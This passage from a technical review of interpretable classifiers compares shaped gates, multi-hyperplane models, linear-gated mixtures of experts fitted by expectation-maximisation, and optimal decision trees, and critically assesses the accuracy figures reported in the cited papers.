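The reduction in parameters, up to 304-fold on Circles, depends on the size of the network used for comparison. The inner circle has half the radius of the outer one, so a square fits between them with room to spare. A network with four ReLU units, one for each side of the square, could represent that boundary with 17 parameters instead of 1,218, although a network this small might be harder to train.

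Iris is the only real data set in the table, and it does not show an advantage for shaped gates. In an earlier version of the paper, the test set was a fifth of the data, or 30 flowers, so misclassifying one more flower lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two models. A larger network in that version got 94.7%, within a point of the shaped gates. Iris is also easy for linear classifiers. Zhang and Zhou report 96.7% accuracy for ordinary three-class logistic regression with ten free parameters, half as many as the ellipsoids, though on different splits of the data.

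Shaped gates may also be sensitive to how training starts. In the main table, the four-parameter gate reaches 98.9% on Circles, but in a separate test in the earlier version, a model with two regions and four parameters reaches 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs. With four regions and 12 parameters, accuracy rose to 99.1% and the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points. If both results describe the same kind of gate, training may fail to put a gate in the right place even when its shape fits the data perfectly.

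Flexible shells need many more parameters as features are added. On Iris, radii that vary as a quadratic function of direction take 20 parameters per gate, which matches four for the centre, 15 for the quadratic and one more. By the same count, 30 features would need 527 per gate. The extra flexibility did not improve accuracy on Iris, where plain balls reached the same 95.3% with 12 parameters in total.

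### Class order and larger problems

Because the chain has an order, the first gate must separate one class from all the others, while later gates have fewer classes to exclude. This restricts the model if the gates are simple. Suppose three classes lie side by side on a line and each gate is one threshold. If an outer class comes first, the first gate cuts it off and the second separates the other two. The middle class cannot come first, because a single threshold cannot separate it from the classes on both sides.

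Zhang and Zhou found this on the Iris data, using two of the four measurements. One species needs at least two straight boundaries to separate it from the rest, and a chain of linear gates failed when that species came first. The chain worked well when another species came first or when the gates were more flexible. They also prove that with linear gates, the inputs for which the class in position i exceeds any chosen probability lie within a convex region bounded by i hyperplanes. In a softmax classifier with k classes, the region for every class can have up to k − 1 bounding hyperplanes. To avoid a bad order, they learn the order during training by repeatedly proposing to swap two classes. On satellite images with six classes, only 20 of the 720 possible fixed orders fitted the training data better than this method did. Even with a learned order, linear gates made more errors than ordinary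 logistic regression on five benchmark data sets and fewer on two others.

Aldroubi tested class order on MNIST with neural-network gates, using ten orders and three training runs for each. Average accuracy per order ranged from 97.26% to 97.60%. The standard deviation between orders was 0.10 points, less than the 0.15 points between runs with the same order. Order therefore made no clear difference to accuracy, as one would expect of gates flexible enough to isolate any digit. The test does not cover ball or ellipsoid gates, where the restriction should matter more, and it does not measure how the traces change with order.

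With neural-network gates, PUNN predicts about as well as a standard network. In the earlier version of the paper, their accuracies on seven small benchmarks differ by at most half a percentage point in either direction. On MNIST, a PUNN with a separate network for each gate reached 97.85% in one run, while a standard network with about a ninth as many parameters reached 98.19%. The current version avoids most of the extra parameters by using one network to compute all the gates.

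Aldroubi used this shared design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The model had 2,000 regions, 20 for each class, and added up the probabilities of a class's regions. It classified 70.65% of the test images correctly, compared with 71.76% for a softmax network of nearly the same size, about 6 million parameters. The gap of 1.11 points is several times the variation between the three runs, so the chain probably did reduce accuracy slightly. It also does little to help a person understand the model, because the last probability in the chain is a product of 1,999 factors, all computed by the same shared network.

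### Several hyperplanes for each class

GMC has no order of classes. Each class j has a few hyperplanes, usually at most four, and hyperplane m gives the input the score

zⱼₘ = wⱼₘ·x + bⱼₘ

The class pools its scores into a single score sⱼ = (1/α) log Σₘ exp(αzⱼₘ), the smooth maximum introduced earlier, and a softmax across the classes turns the pooled scores into probabilities pⱼ. If every class has only one hyperplane, this is ordinary logistic regression for several classes. With more, Prasanth and Sharma measure how much each hyperplane contributes to its class by its responsibility,

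aⱼₘ = exp(αzⱼₘ) / Σₙ exp(αzⱼₙ)

The responsibilities within a class sum to one. They work like a soft gate, but one that needs no parameters of its own.

For example, α is 6 by default at the end of training. If one class then has two hyperplanes with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and its only rival has one with a score of 0.5, the first class's hyperplanes have responsibilities of 0.77 and 0.23. Their pooled score is 1.04, and the first class gets a probability of 0.63.

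Training starts from clusters within each class, and a measure of how well separated the clusters are sets the number of hyperplanes. A penalty on large weights is stronger for hyperplanes with low average responsibility. Prasanth and Sharma intend this to discourage idle hyperplanes, but shrinking a hyperplane's weights may instead leave it unused. Their counts show many idle hyperplanes. On images of digits, two hyperplanes win every case for most classes, and a single one wins 99.9% of the images of 4. They write that GMC gives more hyperplanes to complex digits such as 8 than to simple ones such as 1, but their counts show three in use for 1 and two for 8.

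### The shape of the class regions

When α is very large, class j wins wherever at least one of its hyperplanes scores as high as every hyperplane of every other class:

Region j = ⋃ₘ {x : zⱼₘ(x) ≥ zₖₙ(x) for every class k ≠ j and every n}

For a fixed m, the set in braces is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron, like a region of a linear gate. The class region is a union of these polyhedra, one for each of the class's hyperplanes.

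Prasanth and Sharma describe the class regions more loosely as "finite unions of half spaces", which is correct only if the other classes have a single hyperplane in total. In the exclusive-or square, suppose "same" has the scores x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, and "different" has the scores x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. The first score for "same" is at least as large as both scores for "different" exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both at least zero, and the second is when both are at most zero. The region for "same" therefore consists of two opposite quadrants. This region is not a union of half-spaces, because every half-space contains points outside the two quadrants. The distinction matters when stating a rule, because a point in a polyhedron must satisfy all of its inequalities, whereas a point in a union of half-spaces needs to satisfy only one.

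At α = 6 the polyhedra are approximate. With four hyperplanes, the bound given earlier is (log 4)/6, or about 0.23, so the sharp rule can give a different class only where the best scores of two classes are within 0.23 of each other.

Classifiers with several hyperplanes per class and a hard maximum are older than GMC. *Growing Adaptive Multi-Hyperplane Machines* (Djuric, Wang and Vucetic, 2020) proves that such a model can fit any training set in which identical inputs never have different labels. The proof takes a bowl-shaped function, such as ‖x‖², and uses its tangent at each training example as a hyperplane with that example's label. Each tangent touches the bowl only at its own example and lies below it elsewhere, so at every example, its own tangent scores highest. With ‖x‖², the result is the nearest-prototype rule with every training example as a prototype. The shape of the regions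 therefore doesn't limit what the model can fit, but the proof uses one hyperplane per training example, and a model with that many would be useless to a reader.

### What a hyperplane explains

On the five data sets for which Prasanth and Sharma report responsibilities, the leading hyperplane has an average responsibility between 0.972 and 0.993, so one linear formula accounts for nearly all of a class's score on a typical input. On WDBC, which describes 569 breast tumours with 30 features each, the leading hyperplane is always one of the same two for each class. These four hyperplanes have 124 parameters in total, and a single decision usually depends on two of the four.

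It depends on two because a class wins only by comparison. If hyperplane m leads in class j and hyperplane n leads in its closest rival k, then approximately

log(pⱼ / pₖ) = (wⱼₘ − wₖₙ)·x + bⱼₘ − bₖₙ

The decision depends on the differences between the hyperplanes' weights. Prasanth and Sharma propose listing the features with the largest weights in each active hyperplane, along with their signs, but that list can be misleading. As with a linear gate, adding the same vector to every hyperplane's weights changes no prediction, but it can reverse the sign of any weight. A positive weight on tumour size in a "malignant" hyperplane doesn't show that larger tumours are more likely to be classed as malignant, because the "benign" hyperplane may have a larger weight on the same feature.

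A bigger obstacle is an optional step that Prasanth and Sharma use on data with curved class boundaries. It replaces the original features with cosines and sines of random weighted sums of them, a technique called random Fourier features, and fits the hyperplanes to these new inputs. Each weight in a hyperplane then applies to a mixture of all the features, and the hyperplane corresponds to a wavy surface in the original space, so the class regions are no longer polyhedra that a person could describe in terms of income or tumour size. When there are many features, the method may first compress them into a smaller number of combinations, which makes the hyperplanes even harder to relate to the original measurements. GMC uses the original features directly on Iris, WDBC and Wine, a set of 178 wines from three grape varieties.

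### Accuracy and speed of GMC

Prasanth and Sharma compared GMC with eight other methods. The table shows the share of test cases that GMC and three of those methods classified correctly. The kernel machine is a support vector machine that scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples. LightGBM adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees.

| Data | GMC | Logistic regression | Kernel machine | LightGBM |
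|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched clusters | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Circles | 0.994 | 0.486 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Moons | 0.948 | 0.860 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Spirals | 0.968 | 0.558 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Iris | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| Wine | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| WDBC | 0.970 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.968 |
| Digits | 0.963 | 0.902 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

GMC most clearly outperforms logistic regression on artificial data that no single hyperplane can separate. The two tie on Iris, and GMC is about two points ahead on Wine and WDBC. On Digits, the hardest of the real data sets, with 1,797 images of 64 pixels, GMC is 1.8 points behind the kernel machine. GMC used the Fourier step in that comparison, which makes the model hard to read, so the loss can't be attributed to keeping the model readable.

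Some of the other methods may have been poorly tuned. On WDBC, the kernel machine scored 0.912 and both linear methods scored 0.947. With suitable settings, a kernel machine of this type can closely approximate a linear classifier, so its 3.5-point deficit suggests a problem with the settings or the preparation of the data. GMC's lead over the kernel machine on WDBC is therefore weak evidence that GMC is the better method.

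The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Prasanth and Sharma say they averaged over three random seeds and kept 20% of the data for testing. For Iris, that means three tests of 30 flowers, whose average could be 0.967 or 0.978 but not 0.973. A second table gives GMC 0.975 on Moons, 0.981 on Wine and 0.980 on WDBC, with no explanation of why these differ from the figures in the first. The second table compares GMC with two other readable models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The three models score within 1.2 points of one another on every data set, and GMC scores below at least one of the other two on Wine and Digits.

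GMC classified an input in 0.9 to 2.2 microseconds on a laptop processor, compared with 1.9 to 8.4 for the kernel machine. It computes one weighted sum per hyperplane, so it should be fast. But the timings are not reliable enough to rank the methods. LightGBM came out faster than logistic regression on every data set, although it evaluates hundreds of trees and logistic regression computes only a few weighted sums. A linear support vector machine took up to three times as long as logistic regression, which does the same arithmetic.

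Older models of the same family have been tested on larger datasets. In *Trading Representability for Scalability* (2011), Wang, Djuric and colleagues trained a classifier with several hyperplanes per class and a hard maximum on 8 million images of characters. Training took 300 seconds on one processor core, and the classifier made errors on 0.54% of test images. A linear classifier given the same time made errors on 2.03%, and a kernel machine trained for two days on 512 processors made errors on 0.43%. Extra hyperplanes do not always help. When Zhang and Zhou ran the same method on smaller benchmarks, it made more errors than logistic regression on four of them, including 12.5% against 8.6% on a set of image segments. Djuric and colleagues attribute the method's lower accuracy than kernel machines to its training procedure, since their proof rules out the shape of the regions as the cause.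 They narrowed the gap by duplicating hyperplanes during training, but this leaves a person with more hyperplanes to read.

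## Linear gates that share inputs among local models

PUNN and GMC attach classes directly to regions. A mixture of experts instead keeps the gate separate from the local models, and training must learn both at once. The best gate depends on what each local model does well, which in turn depends on the inputs the gate sends it. The designs below use the linear softmax gate described earlier, whose regions are convex polyhedra, and let several local models share each training example until a division of the inputs emerges.

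### Local models that compete

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) starts from the problem that training one network on several subtasks slows learning, because corrections for one subtask disturb weights that another relies on. A gate that sends each case to a separate local model avoids this interference, but earlier systems either needed the division to be known in advance or trained the local models on the error of their blended output. The second approach trains each local model to cancel the others' errors, so many of them end up contributing to each case.

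Jacobs and colleagues changed the error to

E = −log Σᵢ gᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

where d is the desired output, oᵢ is the output of local model i and gᵢ is its gate weight. Each local model now has to produce the whole answer by itself, and if the gate weights start out equal, the one that fits a case best also adapts to it fastest.

They tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two resonant frequencies from each recording. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and different local models specialised in different pairs. With four linear local models, training took 1,124 passes through the data on average, compared with 2,209 for a network with six hidden units. Both classified 90% of the test cases correctly. An informal re-run, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, found a clean division between front and back vowels but did not reproduce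 the twofold speedup in training.

*Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1991) extended the idea to a tree of gates. The top gate divides the input space, the gates below it divide each part again, and a local model's weight is the product of the gate weights on the path to it. Jordan and Jacobs fitted this hierarchy by gradient ascent, which was slow. Their later paper (memo 1993, journal 1994) used expectation-maximisation (EM) instead.

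Jordan and Jacobs tested predictions of the accelerations of a simulated robot arm's four joints from twelve inputs, measuring squared error relative to that of always predicting the average. A hierarchy with 16 linear local models reached 0.10 after 35 passes through the data, and a network of similar size reached 0.09 after 5,500. Five of the network's ten runs failed and are left out of its average, while all ten runs of the hierarchy succeeded. Decision trees had errors of 0.17 with axis-aligned splits and 0.13 with oblique ones. Since the task was to predict numbers, the result is better evidence of the speed of fitting than of accuracy in classification.

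### One round of expectation-maximisation

Fitting would be easy if every training example were labelled with the local model that should handle it. Each local model would train on its own examples, and the gate would be an ordinary classifier that predicts the labels. EM treats these labels as missing data. In each round, it estimates them as probabilities, called responsibilities, and then refits the local models and the gate as if the estimates were observed.

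In the notation used earlier, the responsibility of local model j for an example with input x and correct class y is

hⱼ = gⱼ(x) pⱼ(y | x) / Σₖ gₖ(x) pₖ(y | x)

The gate weight gⱼ(x) depends only on the input, while the responsibility also depends on the correct class and so can be computed only during training. The responsibility exceeds the gate weight when local model j gives the correct class a higher probability than the mixture does.

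The exclusive-or square shows how a division can grow out of almost nothing. Suppose that the gate starts by giving local models A and B a weight of 0.5 everywhere, and that the local models differ only slightly. A gives "same" a probability of σ(x₂), and B gives it σ(−x₂). At the corner (1, 1), where "same" is correct, A gives the correct class 0.73 and B gives it 0.27. A's responsibility is therefore

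0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

The same calculation gives A 0.73 at the other right-hand corner and 0.27 at both left-hand corners.

Next, EM refits each local model to all four examples, using the responsibilities as weights. At the two upper corners, A now has an example of "same" with a weight of 0.73 and one of "different" with a weight of 0.27. Logistic regression therefore gives "same" a probability of 0.73 there, and A does not change. EM also refits the gate by logistic regression, with the responsibilities as targets. The gate now gives A a weight of σ(x₁), which is 0.73 on the right and 0.27 on the left. The mixture's probability for the correct class rises from 0.50 to 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61 at every corner.

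| Round | Responsibility of A at the right-hand corners | Probability of the correct class after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

From the second round on, the gate and the local models reinforce each other, and EM soon reaches the cut at x₁ = 0. Jordan and Jacobs note that no round of EM can lower the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to all the training labels together. In practice, EM climbs to a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest one.

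### Shallow trees behind a gate that a person can draw

*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) uses small decision trees as the local models. The linear gate provides oblique boundaries, which axis-aligned trees can only approximate, and the small trees keep the rules within each region short. The configuration tested has three trees of depth two, with at most nine threshold tests in total. Each prediction uses only the tree with the highest gate weight, so a person can retrace a decision by finding the region and applying at most two threshold tests.

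The gate can use all the features or only two. With two features and three regions, it has six free parameters, and one two-dimensional plot can show all its boundaries. The user may choose two familiar features or let an importance ranking select them. Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the gate's inputs strongly influence the division that training produces.

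The table shows test accuracy on eight public datasets. The single tree is the best of three trees with depths of two, three and four. The random forest combines the votes of 100 trees with no depth limit.

| Data | Mixture, two-feature gate | Mixture, full gate | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Banknotes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
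| Breast tumours | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Car ratings | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Iris | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Steel faults | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Student results | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The two-feature gate beats the single trees on six of the eight datasets, and it is much worse than the full gate only on car ratings. However, Brüggenjürgen and colleagues searched 500 combinations of settings for each version of the mixture and left the trees and forests at or near their defaults, so the comparison favors the mixture. Even so, the forest leads by 18 points on car ratings and 10 on steel faults. A reviewer at appliedAI, a German AI organization, recommends the method for small datasets with simple boundaries but doubts that small trees and a linear gate can work on complex data with many features.

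### Different kinds of local model

Trees suit some regions badly however the gate divides the space. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore let three kinds of local model compete behind one linear gate:

- a shallow decision tree
- a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the hyperplane that leaves the widest margin between them
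- quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which describes each class as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre, spread and orientation, so that the boundary between two classes can be an ellipse or another quadratic curve

The support vector machine produces a score, which a fitted logistic curve converts into a probability. EM can then compare all three kinds of model by the probability they give to the correct class. Chatterjee and colleagues contrast their responsibilities with "heuristic confidence-based" ones, but the Mixture of Decision Trees multiplies the same two quantities and normalises them in the same way.

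Refitting the gate exactly would require an iterative logistic regression in every round. Both papers take a cheaper least-squares step instead. Let T be the table of responsibilities, with one row per example and one column per local model, let G be the matching table of gate weights, and let X hold the inputs. The update regresses the gap between the tables on the inputs and adds a multiple of the result to the gate's coefficients Θ:

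B = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(T − G)

Θ ← Θ + γB

In the first round on the exclusive-or square, the gap for A is −0.23 at the left-hand corners and 0.23 at the right-hand ones. With a step size γ of 1, A's gate weight there rises from 0.50 to 0.61, while an exact refit would raise it to 0.73.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that any γ between 0 and 2 leaves the gate's fit to the responsibilities at least as good as before. Along the direction B, the slope of that fit equals the squared size of XB, written A below, and the curvature is at most A as well. A step of γ therefore improves the fit by at least

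γA − γ²A/2

which is positive when γ is below 2. The proof covers only the gate. The local models could still lower the likelihood of the whole mixture when they are refitted, because trees and support vector machines optimise other criteria. With logistic local models a full guarantee is possible. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Model Selection and Stable Optimization for Softmax-Gated Multinomial-Logistic Mixture of Experts*, give closed-form updates for both parts that never lower the likelihood.

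### Results of the heterogeneous mixture

Chatterjee and colleagues split each dataset at random ten times, with 75% for training and 25% for testing. They used the same training options and initialisation throughout. The mixture's two accuracies in the table are for trees of depth two and three. The shares show how often each kind of local model had the highest gate weight.

| Data | Random forest | Mixture | Trees | Support vector machine | QDA |
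|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.94 | 0.95, 0.93 | 62.1% | 0% | 37.9% |
| Rice varieties | 0.92 | 0.93, 0.92 | 42.2% | 23.6% | 34.2% |
| Voting records | 0.96 | 0.95, 0.95 | 47.5% | 2.1% | 50.3% |
| Breast tumours | 0.94 | 0.91, 0.92 | 52.5% | 0.1% | 47.4% |
| Wine | 0.99 | 0.94, 0.94 | 49.6% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Sonar | 0.80 | 0.71, 0.73 | 32.6% | 0.3% | 67.2% |
| Gym (a control task) | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
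| Adult (census incomes) | 0.79 | 0.85, 0.84 | 7.9% | 90.2% | 1.9% |

The mixture scores within about a point of the forest on Iris, Rice and the voting records. It scores clearly lower on Wine and on Sonar, where the task is to tell mines from rocks by 60 acoustic measurements. On Wine it even scores below the 0.972 that Prasanth and Sharma report for ordinary logistic regression, though on different splits.

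QDA may be part of the reason for the loss on Sonar. With 60 features, it needs 1,830 numbers to describe the spread and orientation of each class, and the training set has only about 78 examples per class. A model this flexible can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still predict poorly. Responsibilities depend on the fit to training examples, so they favor a model that overfits in this way, and the gate sends two thirds of the inputs to QDA.

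The lead on Adult is doubtful. The forest's 0.79 is unusually low for these data, since the small network mentioned at the beginning reached 85.5% on similar census records. Whenever one kind of local model handles more than 90% of the inputs, as on Adult and Gym, Chatterjee and colleagues also train it alone and report the better of the two test accuracies, which helps the mixture.

QDA also took every input on several of the eight artificial datasets. On one of these, with four overlapping bell-shaped clouds, the mixture's reported accuracy is 0.69 against 0.64 for the forest, but QDA alone would have been enough, since the gate did nothing useful. On another of the eight, Rotated Gaussian Slabs, all three kinds of local model received inputs, and the mixture scored 0.72 to 0.73 against 0.69 for the forest.

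Chatterjee and colleagues suggest reading the shares as a description of the data. Heavy use of QDA, for example, would point to curved boundaries. In one of their own tests, that inference would have been wrong. The true boundary was two straight lines meeting at a kink, which two linear models could have represented, but the gate gave QDA the largest share, 41.9%, including most of one straight branch.

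### How fitting goes wrong

EM cannot separate local models that start out identical. If A and B had begun with the same formula on the exclusive-or square, each would have had a responsibility of 0.5 for every example. After every refit, both would then have predicted a useless probability of 0.5 everywhere. A small initial difference decides which solution EM finds. If A and B had differed along x₁ instead of x₂, the gate would have learned the equally correct cut along the horizontal axis.

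Random starts can also leave the procedure at a poor local maximum. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, studied this on artificial data with separate clusters, each with its own linear formula for predicting a number. They started each region's centre at a random data point. The procedure can get stuck when two centres start in one cluster and none in another, because a centre cannot easily move across a wide gap between clusters. With six equally likely clusters and six centres, the chance that every cluster gets a centre is 6!/6⁶, or about 1.5%.

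Some local models can also end up unused. In every run of the vowel experiment, which used four or eight local models, the gate gave practically zero weight to all but two or three. In a hierarchy, a gate near the top can cut off a whole branch, making its parameters useless. The parameter count then overstates what the model can do, although a person has fewer local models to read.

Once a local model has dropped out, it recovers slowly. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) explains why this happens in gradient training. The signal that would raise a local model's gate score is proportional to its current gate weight, and so is the effect of a change in the score on that weight. If there are two local models and the neglected one has a steady advantage, its recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting weight, so a weight of 0.001 takes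 about ten times as long to recover as a weight of 0.01. EM has a related problem, because a local model with a responsibility of 0.001 for each of 1,000 examples effectively has one example to learn from.

When a mixture collapses onto one local model, the fitting may have failed, or one model may be enough for the data. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues say that their mixture usually reduces to a single tree when one is adequate. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for telling the two cases apart, and they used only one initialisation. Fitting the surviving model alone helps distinguish the cases, but repeated starts would help more. If different starts collapse onto different local models, the cause is probably the fitting procedure.

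The opposite failure is a gate that never gives most of the weight to one local model. Suppose three local models have gate weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and give class A probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The mixture gives A a probability of only 0.46 and, with two classes, predicts B, although the local model with the highest gate weight predicts A. The shares in the table above have this weakness because Chatterjee and colleagues credit each input to the local model with the highest gate weight but use all the local models to make the prediction.

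### Remedies

The remedy with the best evidence is to start with more local models than needed and remove the extras. Candocia and colleagues found that for m clusters, success became likely at around m log m local models, which is about 60 for 20 clusters. They also proved that a number of this order is enough if the clusters are far enough apart and the local models start from suitable least-squares fits. In a test with six equally common clusters and 16 local models, all 20 runs succeeded. Training concentrated the gate weights on about six local models, and removing the others barely changed accuracy.

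Tran and colleagues also start with more local models than they need, then merge near-duplicates step by step. They choose when to stop based on the likelihood and the distance between the merged models, so the user fits only one mixture instead of one for every possible number of regions.

Many large language models use a different remedy, a penalty for using local models unequally. In the experiment with 16 local models, Candocia and colleagues found that a mild penalty did not lower the success rate, while stronger ones reduced it from 100% to between 25% and 45%. Strong penalties also made pruning impossible, because the mixture needed nearly all of its local models. A mixture with six useful local models and ten idle ones is better for a human reader than one that spreads the work across all sixteen.

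Annealing makes the responsibilities more even in the early rounds. One version starts with a high temperature T, lowers it gradually to 1, and raises each product gⱼ(x)pⱼ(y | x) to the power 1/T before normalising. With products of 0.4 and 0.1, the responsibilities are 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1 but 0.59 and 0.41 at T = 4, so a local model that starts badly keeps a useful share of the data. Annealing cannot separate identical local models, since their responsibilities are equal at any temperature. The evidence for annealing here is indirect, coming from the similar schedule in GMC.

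*Modular Local Classification via Cluster-Guided Feature Selection in Tabular Data* (Boussaad, 2026) avoids joint fitting altogether. It first groups the inputs into clusters without using their classes, then chooses a logistic regression, tree or support vector machine for each cluster. For a new input, the local models of the two nearest clusters each make a prediction. If they disagree, a classifier trained on all the data decides. Boussaad reports better accuracy than global classifiers on five datasets. However, the cluster borders may not match the places where the classification rule changes, and explaining a decision near a border can involve three models.

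### Making the gate hard after training

The Mixture of Decision Trees trains with a soft gate and predicts with a hard one, so its published accuracies include any loss from the switch. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues give no figures for a soft version, and Chatterjee and colleagues report only blended predictions, so neither paper shows how much accuracy is lost by switching to a hard gate.

A simple calculation limits how much the accuracy of a particular model's soft and hard versions can differ. Suppose the local model with the highest gate weight, g, gives its most probable class a probability of p. The blend gives that class a probability of at least g × p, so if g × p is above one half, both versions make the same decision. For example, the decision cannot change when g = 0.9 and p = 0.6, because the product is 0.54, but it might when g = 0.6 and p = 0.8, which gives 0.48. Accuracy can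 change in either direction by at most the share of inputs whose product is one half or less, and computing that share requires no labels.

Replacing a soft gate with a hard one should have little effect if training has already made the gate nearly hard. In the robot-arm experiment, most responsibilities started near 0.5 and moved close to 0 or 1 during training. Hardening can even help when the gate blends predictions only because training is incomplete. After one round of training on the exclusive-or square, the mixture gives the correct class a probability of 0.61, while a hard gate with the same local models gives it 0.73. Hardening does more harm when the best prediction near a border is a blend, or when the local models have adapted to data they will no longer handle. Refitting each local model on its own region corrects the second problem, but it brings back the noisier estimates that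 soft partitions were meant to avoid.

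## Trees with local models in their leaves

A decision tree divides the input space one split at a time, unlike a linear gate, which sets all its boundaries at once. The first split divides the whole space in two. Each half then either splits again or becomes a leaf, a region with no further splits. The path to a leaf is the list of tests that lead to it, and the tree's depth is the length of its longest path. A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves.

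In an ordinary tree, every input in a leaf gets the same class. A small tree of this kind is easy to read but may be inaccurate. Better splits or a better local model in each leaf can make it more accurate.

### How greedy fitting chooses a split

CART and most other tree algorithms are greedy. They choose the split that looks best for the examples at hand, then do the same on each side, without revising earlier choices. A common way to score splits uses entropy, which measures how mixed two classes are:

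H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of examples in one of the classes. Entropy is 0 if all examples have the same class and 1 if the classes are equally common. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes the greedy rule as picking the split with the lowest average entropy, with each side weighted by its number of examples.

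Suppose that 40 of 100 past borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.97. An income threshold separates 40 borrowers with 30 defaults from 60 borrowers with 10. The two groups have entropies of 0.81 and 0.65, so the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.71. An age threshold gives 25 defaults among 50 younger borrowers and 15 among 50 older ones, for an average of 0.94. The greedy rule therefore splits on income, which gives the lower average entropy.

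This rule can miss splits that only become useful after further splits. On the exclusive-or square, any vertical or horizontal cut between the clusters leaves one cluster of each class on each side. The entropy stays at 1, so no split looks useful, although two levels of splits would separate all four clusters. Babbar and colleagues prove that for any depth limit there are data on which greedy fitting is barely better than guessing, while a method that looks further ahead is almost always right.

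### Searching for the best tree

An optimal tree minimises a score for the whole tree. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, minimise the number of misclassified training examples among all trees up to a given depth. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, add a penalty for size. For ordinary accuracy, their algorithm, GOSDT, minimises

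share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the training examples. The search can prove that no other allowed tree has a lower score. This guarantee applies only to the training data, so a greedy tree may still do better on new data.

In 2017, Bertsimas and Dunn wrote the search for an optimal classification tree as a mixed-integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver can then find the best tree. Brita and colleagues report that such methods still scale poorly beyond a few thousand examples and a depth of three.

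GOSDT is faster because it discards many trees without building them. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.15. A partly built tree has four leaves, and the ones it will not split again already misclassify 12% of the examples. With λ = 0.01, every tree that could grow from it scores at least 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, so the algorithm can discard them all. If the user stops the search early, bounds of this kind show how far the current tree might be from the best one.

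Even so, the search grows quickly. Babbar and colleagues put the worst case at around (2k)^d subproblems for k yes-or-no features and depth d. That is 2.6 million for 20 features at depth four and 320 billion for 100 features at depth five. Greedy fitting time grows only in proportion to the number of examples and features.

Numerical features enlarge the search further, because every possible threshold counts as a yes-or-no feature. One shortcut is never to place a threshold between neighbouring examples of the same class, but Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset on which this lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Brita and colleagues found a shortcut that preserves the best possible training accuracy. It relies on the fact that moving a threshold past five examples can remove at most five errors. If the best subtrees for one threshold make 12 errors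 and the best tree so far makes 7, the search can skip every threshold within five examples of that one.

This made trees of depth four practical on numerical data. Their test accuracy averaged 5% higher than that of CART trees with the same size limit. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the gap averaged one to two percentage points but reached 10 points on some datasets. The gain can also be a smaller tree. On the Monk 2 benchmark, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with nine.

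A full search may not be necessary. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy splits do most of their harm near the root. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches all combinations of the first few splits on the assumption that greedy fitting will complete the tree, then improves the lower parts. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, and scored similarly on test data. Different optimal methods may also reach similar accuracy. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) compared a faster version of GOSDT with a commercial version of optimal classification trees on criminal-justice and credit data. The two had similar test accuracy, and GOSDT was faster.

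### Oblique splits and richer leaves

An axis-aligned split cannot be diagonal, no matter how the tree is searched for. The staircase described earlier needed 50 boxes to follow the line x₂ = x₁ with 1% error, so a tree that produces it must have some paths of at least six tests. An oblique split replaces the staircase with one test, x₂ − x₁ > 0, and two leaves. A logistic regression with a logit proportional to x₂ − x₁ has the same boundary without any split.

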